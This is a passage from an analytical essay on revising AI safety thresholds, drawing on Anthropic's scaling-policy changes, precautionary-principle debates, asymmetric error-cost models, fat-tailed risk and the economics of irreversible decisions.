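Promises that a company will not keep can also mislead outsiders. The commenter who doubted the jailbreak protections had warned for years that Anthropic could not secure its models against states. People replied that the company had committed to doing so, and some kept arguing for a race with China, assuming that American developers could protect their weights. This is one person's account of private conversations, but it shows how an unrealistically strict commitment could make people less cautious.

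Williams and Freund still have serious reservations. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible warning, and that people will not react the same way to a report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk but defends deployment. They are less worried than other critics partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also say that the company will in effect be judging its own safety, and that it should push harder for regulation if it needs collective action.

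Williams and Freund's three options leave out a narrower promise that Anthropic could keep, though they suggest some elsewhere, such as minimum staffing for the company's safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the deployment of models above a certain level of ability. Honesty is a reason to remove a promise that the company will not keep, but not to replace it with as little as possible. The argument also depends on a prediction about the company's own behaviour. Any developer could make a commitment unrealistic by being unwilling to honour it, so outsiders need an independent reason to believe that keeping it would be too burdensome or would do harm.

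### Risks on both sides

Symmetric recalibration has a more general defence in the literature on risk regulation, where critics of precaution argue that safety measures create dangers of their own. *Risk Versus Risk* (1995), edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, calls these countervailing risks, as distinct from the target risk that a measure is meant to reduce. A countervailing risk may resemble the target risk, or it may differ in kind and fall on different people. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions could slow vaccine research and so undo some of the filter's protection against pandemics. A long halt in AI development could harm patients with unrelated diseases by delaying their treatments.

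In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) used this observation to object to a strong version of the principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk that would trigger it. He does not object to weak versions such as the Rio Declaration's.

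Sunstein identifies several ways a precaution can do harm. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested drugs but denies them good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, and a ban on asbestos may lead manufacturers to use substitutes that also cause cancer. Some researchers also believe that expensive regulation causes deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein does not endorse their estimates, but by the most pessimistic one, spending $200 million could cause up to about 30 deaths.

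His example of arsenic in American drinking water combines these problems. Lowering the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives saved ranged from 5 to 112 a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would close some local water companies and drive their customers to private wells with even more arsenic. A regulator who looked only at arsenic in the public supply would think the lower limit was obviously cautious.

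According to Sunstein, precaution usually seems to offer clear guidance because people are looking at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal benefit, and they overlook the wider effects of regulation. In the debate about AI, an engineered pandemic is much easier to picture than a medicine that arrives five years late. That is a reason to estimate both harms before calling the stricter rule cautious, though it doesn't make them equally bad. The estimate should also include any incidental benefits of the stricter rule. For instance, security that protects a model's weights may also protect customers' data.

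The best replies accept that precautions carry risks and try to show that caution can still offer guidance. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, rejects some easier replies. One is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, which does not help if the evidence that the precaution causes harm also meets that minimum. Another is to consider only the danger that the precaution is meant to prevent. But a doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection has no good reason to ignore the risk of breeding resistant bacteria.

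Steel's answer, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, is the consistency requirement. If a ban on nuclear power would cause a serious environmental threat by increasing the use of coal, a version of the precautionary principle that covers all such threats cannot support the ban. It might support stricter rules for reactors instead. The requirement prevents paralysis, but only by making decision-makers examine the risks on both sides. A critic who accepts Steel's answer can't assume that tightening is always cautious, though it may well be in most cases.

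Another reply is to limit precaution to catastrophic outcomes, as Gardiner does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one version of his argument, in which some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain could outweigh them. This removes much of the symmetry in Sunstein's examples, because only another catastrophe would count against a filter that might prevent a pandemic, not lost revenue or irritated customers.

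Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution has almost no drawbacks and is sure to avert a catastrophe, taking it is rational under nearly every theory of rational choice, so agreement about such cases is little help in deciding what to do when the precaution has serious drawbacks or might fail.

Even rules designed for caution can conflict when a precaution might fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the harm to the animals counts as a loss of 5 and the death of the lake as a loss of 12. Under maximin, which compares the worst outcomes, the lake should not be treated, because the worst outcome is a loss of 17 if the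 treatment is tried and fails, but only 12 if nothing is done.

Minimax regret instead favours treating the lake. This rule selects the choice with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best option available in the same circumstances. Treating the lake needlessly or in vain costs 5 more than doing nothing, but failing to treat a lake that could have been saved costs 7 more than treating it. A halt by one AI company is a similar choice, because it might avert a catastrophe, prove unnecessary, or fail because others continue. Wanting to be cautious doesn't settle which of these rules to follow.

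Sunstein adds that uncertainty often shrinks as people learn more, and that gathering information can be better than preparing for the worst case when those preparations are themselves dangerous. This is a reason to prefer rules that a developer can revise, provided the developer can safely wait for the information.

### What a developer should expect to learn

There is also an argument against one-way revision that does not depend on the costs of error. If a developer expects future evidence to show that its threshold is too high, it should lower the threshold now, without waiting for the evidence. This follows from a basic theorem of probability, according to which the probability someone gives to a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities they might give it after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. For a study with two possible results, E and not-E,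 and a hypothesis H:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E)

If one result of a trial would justify more concern about a threshold, another possible result must justify less. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% probability that a threshold is a late trigger. A planned laboratory trial has a 25% chance of producing a worrying result, which would raise that probability to 60%. A reassuring result must then lower it to 20%, because 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3.

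A developer that only ever tightened would respond to half of what it learned. Suppose that it sets its threshold 15 points below its best estimate of where danger begins, measured as the share of a set of dangerous tasks that a model can complete. Five equally reliable studies then arrive one after another, and the developer averages the results so far:

| Study | Its estimate | Average so far | Threshold revised both ways | Threshold only tightened |
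|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 72% | 76% | 61% | 61% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% | 65% | 61% |
| 4 | 76% | 79% | 64% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% | 65% | 61% |

After five studies the best estimate is back where it started, but the threshold that can only tighten is still at 61% because the second study happened to give a low figure. More studies could lower the threshold but never raise it, even if the average did not change.

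John Harris and Søren Holm made a related objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that giving evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety could distort people's beliefs over time and end up doing more harm than good. The philosopher Stephen John has replied that the science used in regulation aims mainly to avoid harm, so it may reasonably follow different standards from science that aims at truth.

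A critic could use John's reply to defend the threshold of 61%. The developer may believe that danger begins at 80% and still choose a lower threshold because a late trigger would be so harmful. But that harm doesn't depend on the order in which the results arrived, so if it justifies a margin of 19 points after the fifth study, it justified at least that margin after the first, when the developer had less evidence.

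The theorem allows tightening and loosening to differ in frequency, since a developer might expect many small loosenings balanced by an occasional large tightening. It can also favour changing a threshold without waiting for new evidence. Testers often get better results from a model as they learn how to prompt it and which tools to give it, and a developer that can foresee this improvement should allow for it from the start. A critic who can show that early tests regularly underestimate models therefore has a good argument for tightening at once.

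A developer that began with a wide safety margin might even expect to loosen its threshold on average. Part of the margin is there because nobody knows where danger begins, and that part should shrink as the estimate of that point becomes more precise, even if the estimate stays the same. Loosening may then show that the original caution worked as intended. This argument assumes that the developer reports its evidence fairly, which outsiders may have good reason to doubt.

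### Where a threshold lies and whether it binds

Defenders of version 3.0 often claim both that Anthropic had put some thresholds in the wrong place and that its binding commitments were a mistake. These claims need different evidence. To show that a threshold is in the wrong place, a developer needs to know what models can do and how much harm people could do with them. Whether a company should bind itself to stop at a threshold depends on other things, including how the promise affects its staff and competitors.

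Karnofsky makes both claims, but his case for the main change in version 3.0 relies on the one about binding commitments. He says he doesn't think unilateral commitments "were ever a good idea", and he attributes the revision mainly to flaws in the policy's design. He does not say Anthropic had discovered that danger begins at a higher level of ability than it had thought. The argument from expected evidence concerns where thresholds belong, so it gives little support to dropping the promise to stop. It applies much better to Anthropic's change to the threshold for autonomous replication.

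A developer could also accept the whole argument for symmetric recalibration and still keep a binding halt. Laws bind people until a legislature amends them, and a company could likewise obey its current threshold while it gathered evidence for a new one. The important question is how easily the company can amend the rule when it becomes inconvenient. A commenter on Karnofsky's post compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then shares them a week later under a clause that lets it change its privacy policy. Karnofsky responds to the general worry by saying that the RSP was far from easy to change, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and it took a year. But he also wants future revisions to be somewhat easier.

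The zone of ambiguity connects the two claims. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for developers to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. If he is right, developers could set two thresholds instead, a low one that triggers safeguards when nobody can rule out danger and a higher one that triggers a binding halt when the evidence would convince outsiders. But convincing evidence might arrive only after a model had done serious harm, so the right distance between the thresholds would depend on how much worse it is to stop too late than too early.

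## How unequal error costs set a threshold

A simple model can turn a judgement about how much worse it is to stop too late than too early into a threshold. Suppose a single score measures an AI system's dangerous ability, and danger begins at an unknown score D. A developer applies safeguards to every system that scores at or above a chosen threshold t, so a higher t is more permissive. If t is above D, it is a late trigger, and each point above D has a cost of a. If t is below D, it is an early trigger, and each point below D has a cost of b. The scores and costs in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured D for any real danger.

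### The best threshold

The developer can find the best t by asking whether to raise it by one more point. If danger begins below t, raising it makes the trigger one point later and costs a. If danger begins above t, raising it makes the trigger one point less early and saves b. Let p be the probability that danger begins below t. On average, the extra point costs p × a and saves (1 − p) × b. The developer should keep raising the threshold until the two are equal:

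p × a = (1 − p) × b, which gives p = b/(a + b)

So the best threshold is the score at which the probability that danger has already begun is b/(a + b). If the two errors are equally bad, this probability is 50%. If a late trigger is nine times as bad as an early one, it is 10%.

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Economists use the same rule for forecasts whose errors cost more in one direction, a problem Clive Granger studied in 1969. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that if costs rise in proportion to the error, the best forecast is a quantile of the forecaster's beliefs, a value that the outcome has a given probability of falling below, whatever shape those beliefs take.

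A forecast is called biased when the forecaster deliberately leans toward the less harmful error. A threshold chosen this way has the same bias. If late triggers are nine times as bad as early ones, the developer should expect its threshold to trigger too early nine times out of ten. So even if Anthropic's original threshold for autonomous replication was too low, as the company now believes, that does not show that it chose badly in 2023.

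For a numerical example, suppose the developer's beliefs about D follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 20. Suppose also that a is nine times b. The 10% point of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so:

t = 100 − 1.28 × 20 = 74.4

The safety margin is 25.6 points. If b is 1 and a is 9, a threshold with this margin has an expected cost of about 35, compared with about 80 for a threshold at the best estimate of 100.

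### When learning favours loosening

With this cost ratio, the best safety margin is always 1.28 times the spread, so it grows and shrinks with the developer's uncertainty. The table shows the best threshold after different kinds of news, and which way a developer should move its threshold from a starting point of 100 (no margin) or 74.4.

| What the developer now believes | Mean | Spread | Best threshold | First set at 100 | First set at 74.4 |
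|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as at drafting | 100 | 20 | 74.4 | Tighten | Keep |
| Same estimate, half the uncertainty | 100 | 10 | 87.2 | Tighten | Loosen |
| Lower estimate, half the uncertainty | 80 | 10 | 67.2 | Tighten | Tighten |
| Same estimate, more uncertainty | 100 | 30 | 61.6 | Tighten | Tighten |

The precautionary reply is right about the developer that started at 100. That developer treated the two errors as equally bad when it drafted the rule, so it should tighten in every row, even after halving its uncertainty. The developer that started at 74.4 had already allowed for its uncertainty and for a late trigger being worse than an early one. Once it halves its uncertainty, the same cost ratio justifies raising its threshold to 87.2.

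Unequal error costs can therefore favour either tightening or loosening, depending on whether the first threshold included a safety margin and whether the uncertainty has since grown or shrunk. The best estimate also matters, but greater precision can outweigh a fall in it. For example, after the spread has halved, the mean could fall from 100 to 87.2 before a threshold of 74.4 became too permissive.

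Mistakes in revising the threshold also have unequal costs. With a spread of 10, the best threshold is 87.2, which has an expected cost of about 18. Leaving the threshold at 74.4, 12.8 points too low, raises the expected cost to about 26. Loosening it to 100, 12.8 points too high, raises the expected cost to about 40. Refusing to loosen is a smaller mistake in this case than abandoning the margin, so a developer that is unsure how far to loosen has reason to err towards loosening too little.

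Reassuring evidence does not always justify loosening either. In the laboratory trial imagined earlier, the developer first put the probability that its threshold was a late trigger at 30%, then lowered it to 20% after a reassuring result. If late triggers are nine times as bad as early ones, the developer should accept a probability of at most 10%. It should have tightened the threshold before the trial, and it should still tighten it afterwards, though by less.

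Outsiders can rarely check real frameworks this way, because developers seldom publish the probability of error they are willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that thresholds include safety margins, since dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. But all 12 companies in the study scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy did state a margin, in the form of a sixfold buffer. Without a figure like that, a critic cannot tell whether a developer that loosens a threshold is giving up a margin it no longer needs or had no margin in the first place.

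### How much worse a late trigger is

The next table keeps the mean at 100 and shows how much the cost ratio matters.

| Cost of a late trigger relative to an early one | Accepted probability of a late trigger | Best threshold, spread 20 | Best threshold, spread 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 25% | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| 9 | 10% | 74.4 | 87.2 |
| 99 | 1% | 53.5 | 76.7 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 38.2 | 69.1 |

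People who disagree about the ratio will want very different thresholds. But if they agree that late triggers are worse than early ones, they should also agree that halving the spread is a reason to raise a threshold that was right before. Someone who thinks late triggers are far worse should start with a much lower threshold and expect to raise it more as the uncertainty shrinks. Halving the spread raises the best threshold by 23 points at a ratio of 99, compared with 13 at a ratio of 9. If early triggers were worse, the best threshold would be above 100 and would fall as the uncertainty shrank.

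The ratio also depends on what the threshold triggers. Triggering too early does less harm when it only adds classifiers than when it halts development. If the ratio is 99 for the classifiers and 3 for the halt, the developer should add classifiers at 53.5 and halt development at 86.5. The 33-point gap is a rough guide to how far apart the thresholds for safeguards and for a halt should be. Halving the spread would halve the gap.

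A company that counted only its own losses would choose a lower ratio of late-trigger cost to early-trigger cost than the public would, because it bears much of the cost of an early trigger but only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Publishing the probability of a late trigger that it accepts would at least reveal the ratio it chose. For example, a developer willing to accept a 25% chance of a late trigger is treating a late trigger as only three times as costly as an early one.

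### Costs that do not rise in proportion

A trigger twice as late might do far more than twice the harm. Christoffersen and Diebold analyse such a case, linex loss, in which loss rises almost linearly with errors in one direction and exponentially with errors in the other. If beliefs are normally distributed, the safety margin then grows with the square of their standard deviation. At the other extreme, a late trigger might lead to a single catastrophe that is equally bad however late the trigger was.

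These assumptions are easiest to compare if the costs in each case are chosen to give a threshold of 74.4 when the mean is 100 and the spread is 20:

| Cost of a late trigger | Best threshold, spread 10 | Best threshold, spread 20 | Best threshold, spread 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, however late | 82.9 | 74.4 | 70.4 |
| Proportional to lateness | 87.2 | 74.4 | 61.6 |
| Accelerating with lateness | 93.6 | 74.4 | 42.3 |

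The threshold moves in the same direction in each row, but by very different amounts. In the accelerating case, being 10 points late costs about 2.4 times as much as being 10 early, while being 50 points late costs about 110 times as much as being 50 early. Large errors therefore make up most of the expected cost, and they become much less likely as the spread shrinks. A critic who believes that harm accelerates thus has a stronger case for tightening when uncertainty grows and for loosening when it shrinks. None of these versions accounts for how hard each error is to undo.

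### Fat tails

A normal distribution assigns very little probability to values far from its mean, so it may poorly describe beliefs about an unfamiliar danger. The Student-t distribution has a similar shape near the centre but gives extreme values more probability. Suppose the developer's beliefs follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, centred at 100 with a scale of 20, and that costs are again proportional to the error. At a cost ratio of 9, where the developer accepts a 10% chance of a late trigger, the best threshold falls from 74.4 under the normal distribution to 67.2. At a ratio of 99, where the developer accepts only a 1% chance, it falls much further, from 53.5 to 9.2.

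Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that such tails are almost unavoidable when people face catastrophes outside their experience. Someone who believes that outcomes are normally distributed usually has to estimate the spread from limited observations. The true spread might be larger than those observations suggest, so their beliefs about the next outcome follow a Student-t distribution instead. Under Weitzman's assumptions, as disasters get larger, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of avoiding them rises. Unless something limits the damage, there is then no limit to how much society should give up today for a little more security in the future.

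Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem and described it as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle". More data does not remove the problem, because extreme events are rarely observed and people learn mostly about the middle of a distribution.

The theorem provides the best mathematical case for a ban on loosening. If costs grow exponentially and beliefs follow a Student-t distribution, the expected cost of a late trigger is infinite however low the threshold is. A developer that accepted both assumptions would have to apply its safeguards to every model, and no finite number of tests would justify an exemption.

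Weitzman asked whether his principle would freeze all progress if people took it too literally, and he thought its relevance had to be judged case by case. He listed "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes but considered climate change more worrying than the others. Astronomers have good evidence about how often large asteroids hit the Earth, for instance, while nobody has seen how the planet responds to greenhouse gases released this quickly. Advanced AI resembles climate change in this respect, since there is no long record of what happens when models become much more capable.

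To obtain finite answers, Weitzman assumed a lower limit on consumption, which he based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With one of his illustrative values, it would be worth giving up about 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The answer depends heavily on this value, and he admitted that nobody knows the right one.

Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that fat tails alone do not produce the dismal result. The theorem also requires the loss to become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. On that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small its chance of hitting Earth, which Nordhaus considered unrealistic. The tail also has to be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk. He examined falls in output in 188 countries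 between 1950 and 2007 and concluded that the tail was too thin to produce the dismal result at normal levels of risk aversion.

Evidence can also limit the uncertain quantity. Nordhaus used about 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, which ruled out the infinite result. A developer could similarly argue that danger does not begin at the scores reached by weaker models that people have used for years. If the developer were certain that D was above 40, for example, the expected cost would be finite even with exponential costs, and a best threshold would exist.

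Weitzman had already objected that a limit only replaces infinity with a number that may be enormous and depends on where the limit is set. This remains a serious problem for AI, because a few years without a catastrophe provide a much less secure limit than the ice cores do, and little evidence about harms that take time to appear.

Nordhaus also pointed out that a disaster can dominate the expected loss without affecting the choice of policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, the chance of being hit by one would be no reason to prefer one policy over another. Similarly, a catastrophe that would happen whatever threshold a developer chose adds the same amount to the expected loss under every threshold.

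He illustrates a useful check with the question of how far from a fault line people should be allowed to build. Planners can first consider earthquakes likely to happen once in a century, then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer ones. If the best distance soon stops changing, the extreme tail does not determine the decision. A developer could do the same with increasingly unlikely ways for danger to begin early. If the best threshold kept falling, tests that only narrowed the middle of the distribution would give the developer little reason to loosen. Fat tails can therefore justify a wider margin and a demand for stronger evidence before loosening, but they justify a complete ban only if nothing limits either the harm or how early danger might begin.

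### New threats

Research can reveal dangers that a developer did not consider when setting a threshold, so it does not always make the developer more certain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly new dangers appeared in cyberattacks. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort money from them. By November, Anthropic had reported a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations by itself. A threshold designed for models that assist human attackers may be wrong for models that can carry out most of an attack themselves.

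A possible new threat can lower the best threshold considerably. Suppose the developer has reduced its spread to 10 and raised its threshold to 87.2. It then learns of another possible route to harm, which would become dangerous at a score of about 50, also with a spread of 10. The best threshold falls to 79.8 if the developer thinks there is an 8% probability that this route is real, and to 59.7 if it thinks the probability is 12%.

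The drop is so large because the developer accepts only a 10% chance of a late trigger. Once the new route alone is more likely than that, the developer has to set the threshold low enough to cover it. This is a reason to tighten even if the developer's research on the original threat was sound. By the same calculation, evidence that reduced the probability from 12% to 8% would justify raising the threshold by about 20 points. In practice, nobody could estimate the probability that precisely, so the formula would be little help in choosing between the two thresholds.

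### Thresholds based on numbers

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that Campos's criticism of capability thresholds set without a risk threshold still largely applies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had called for risk thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model.

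Several groups have tried to supply the missing numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a risk into scenarios and estimates how often each begins, how likely it is to continue to the end, and how much harm would result. Together, these estimates can give an expected annual damage, which a developer or regulator can compare with a limit such as $1 billion. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities so that evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. They want quantitative thresholds that account for uncertainty, and they illustrate the method with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold.

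Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) did a full calculation for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's April 2026 Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

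Most of the inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses, but some conclusions depend on them less than others. The added harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion limit across the whole confidence interval for the cost of cybercrime. Whether the harm from vetted access would exceed it depends on that cost and on how well the vetting works. The calculation ignores the help AI gives defenders. That help may be greatest against common attacks such as phishing, which account for about 73% of the added harm. Even if it cut the harm from those attacks by 75%, about $31 billion would remain.

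This approach limits the harm from dangerous models but ignores the harm from early triggers, such as preventing legitimate security work when a developer restricts access. A fixed limit prevents a developer from justifying a large public risk by pointing to its own profits, which is close to what Campos wanted from a risk threshold. But it cannot show whether the protection outweighs the harm from restrictions, and someone still has to decide where to set the limit.

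The lowest trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network at a rate distinguishable from zero. This trigger does not rely on the dollar figures. No model had completed the attack before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Triggering safeguards this early provides some safety margin, since a model that occasionally succeeds may still be far too unreliable for attackers to depend on.

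For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to calculate a threshold. Tests mostly measure whether a model can provide information, and no agreed tests exist for how much AI helps with some of the later practical steps. Developers have acted without a calculated threshold. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, and OpenAI applied its "High" biological classification to GPT-5 despite having no definitive evidence that the model met the standard. Neither company had to believe that its model was probably dangerous to justify this. If triggering safeguards too late is nine times as bad as triggering them too early, any probability of danger above 10% is enough to justify acting.

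## Irreversible harm and irreversible delay

The threshold model in the previous section included how bad each error would be, but not whether the developer could correct it later. A company that blocks too many biology questions can unblock them next month, but it cannot get the copies back after publishing a dangerous model's weights. Economists have studied choices like these since the 1970s, mostly involving forests, farmland and pollution. They found that an irreversible step has a hidden disadvantage when better information is on its way, because anyone who takes the step now gives up the chance to use that information.

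Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an area of wilderness that its owner could preserve or develop. If the owner may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, preserving it for now is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests. Economists call this extra value of waiting quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk.

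Quasi-option value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and waiting brings information. If nobody can resolve the uncertainty, "there is nothing to be gained by delay", according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis. In the chapter's example, a forest would yield 140 if the owner waited and then cleared it, while preserving it would yield 320 if it turned out to be valuable and 60 if it did not. An owner who waits can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if not, but one who commits to preservation today may get only 60.

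### A two-period example

Suppose a developer has a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing the model brings benefits of 40 in each of two periods, but a dangerous model also does harm of 1,000, whichever period the developer releases it in. The developer cannot withdraw the model after release. By waiting one period, the developer may learn for certain whether the model is dangerous. These numbers are illustrative.

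| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 40 + 40 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 30 |
| Hold for one period, learn the truth, release if safe | 0.95 × 40 | 38 |
| Hold for one period, learn nothing, then decide | Releasing would yield 40 − 50 = −10, so the developer keeps holding | 0 |
| Never release | No benefit and no harm | 0 |

Holding the model for one period and learning whether it is dangerous is better than either releasing it now or never releasing it, which are worth 30 and 0. The developer loses 40 in benefits by waiting but avoids a net expected loss of 48, which is the expected harm of 50 minus the 2 in expected second-period benefits from a dangerous model. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the same rule for business investment, which is to go ahead with an irreversible project only if the loss from delay would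 exceed the value of the information gained by waiting.

Economists disagree about which number to call the quasi-option value. The OECD uses the gain over the best choice available without waiting, which is 8 in this example and is the number the developer's decision depends on. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) uses the value of learning to someone who is already holding, which is 38.

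The example also counts against a ban on loosening. Holding is worth 38 only because the developer releases the model in the 95% of cases where it proves safe. A permanent hold is worth nothing, which is worse than releasing at once. Above an 8% chance of danger, a permanent hold would be better than immediate release, but holding until the developer knew whether the model was safe would still be better than both. Quasi-option value therefore supports a temporary restriction that the developer can lift, and a rule that could never be loosened would destroy that value.

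The case for holding is fairly fragile at these numbers. If holding caused an unrecoverable loss of 10, its value would fall from 38 to 28, and releasing now would be better. A test that missed one dangerous model in five would have a similar effect, reducing the value of holding to 28.4. If the chance of danger were below about 4.2%, the developer should release immediately even if it could learn the truth by waiting.

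Now suppose the developer can withdraw the model after one period, when half the harm has happened, and knows by then whether it is dangerous. Release brings 40 in the first period and an expected 38 in the second, and the expected harm falls to 25:

40 + 38 − 0.05 × 500 = 53

Releasing is now better than holding, even if holding would also have revealed the truth. The ability to withdraw the model adds 23 to the value of releasing it, but only if the developer learns of the danger in time. If the developer learned nothing, it would leave the model available, and the expected value of releasing would again be 30. Holding would still be better than releasing and withdrawing if a dangerous model would do more than 1,600 of harm, because too much of the damage would come before the withdrawal.

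### How expected learning affects caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how far this reasoning extends. He compared people who have the same beliefs today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. For an all-or-nothing irreversible choice, if someone who expects to learn little would hold back, so would someone who expects to learn more. A person who has taken the irreversible step has nothing left to decide and can't use new information, so expecting more of it can only make holding back more attractive.

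He found the same pattern for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways. The more the planner expects to learn, the less farmland they should pave at first. But information affects the initial decision only if it could change what the planner does later. If the planner would keep all the remaining farmland in either of two situations, learning which one they are in makes no difference. A further evaluation gives a developer a reason to delay a release only if some possible result would change its decision. Anthropic's quick biology tests had little value for such decisions once its models had entered the zone of ambiguity.

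The effect does not hold for every irreversible choice. Epstein also considered a person who spreads their wealth over three periods and will learn more about the return on savings before deciding how much to save in the second. Spending is irreversible, which is a reason to save more now and keep options open. But better information also improves the person's prospects, which is a reason to spend more now. The outcome depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they get richer. Expecting to learn more increases saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, reduces it if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

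In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar split for a product that may turn out to be toxic. In their model, society consumes the product in two periods, and the damage depends on total consumption and on the product's toxicity, which researchers are still measuring. Better research will let society adjust more efficiently later, which is a reason to consume more now. But it also makes later consumption depend more on the research findings, and a society that prepares for this extra risk will consume less now.

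Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function v, which gives the value of each level of consumption. The relevant properties are absolute risk aversion, A, and absolute prudence, P, which measures how strongly people want to save when their future becomes riskier:

A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″

Expecting to learn more reduces early consumption only if P is greater than 2A. Economists often assume that relative risk aversion is a constant, γ. In that case A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. For many other utility functions, the condition guarantees lower early consumption only for certain kinds of risk, such as small risks or risks with two possible levels of damage.

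They then added irreversibility by assuming that society could not remove the toxic product faster than it decayed. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, raising expected learning from none to the highest level they tried reduced early consumption from 10 to 4 without this constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ at 2, the constraint favoured caution while the other effects worked against it, and more learning could raise or lower consumption.

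For AI, Epstein's all-or-nothing case is closest to the decision to publish a model's weights. The toxic product is a better comparison for decisions of degree, such as how quickly to give more customers access to a model whose harm builds up with use. A developer that expects much better monitoring in six months might expand access slowly until it can tell how much use is safe, or faster because it will soon be able to catch problems early, and theory alone does not show which is right.

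These results concern how much people expect to learn, not how uncertain they are now. Epstein found no general relationship between the effects of earlier learning and those of less initial uncertainty. The precautionary reply, however, starts from the developer's ignorance when it drafted the rule. If nobody expects that ignorance to shrink, quasi-option value gives no reason to wait. There may be other reasons for caution, such as a dislike of unknown probabilities. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list this dislike alongside irreversibility as a possible justification for the principle.

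### When a precaution is irreversible

Precautions can also be irreversible. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that environmental policies often require spending, such as on scrubbers for power stations, that society cannot recover. Unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait for better information before adopting a policy, just as irreversible pollution is a reason not to wait.

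In one of Pindyck's examples, society can pay $2 billion to eliminate 300,000 tons of emissions a year permanently. The pollutant accumulates, and the damage each ton does changes unpredictably over time. If future damage were certain, society should act once each ton in the environment did $16 of damage a year. When the damage has a volatility of 20% a year, society should wait until it reaches $32, and at 40% volatility until it reaches about $60. If the damage is now $20, society should act immediately under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but wait under Pindyck's model.

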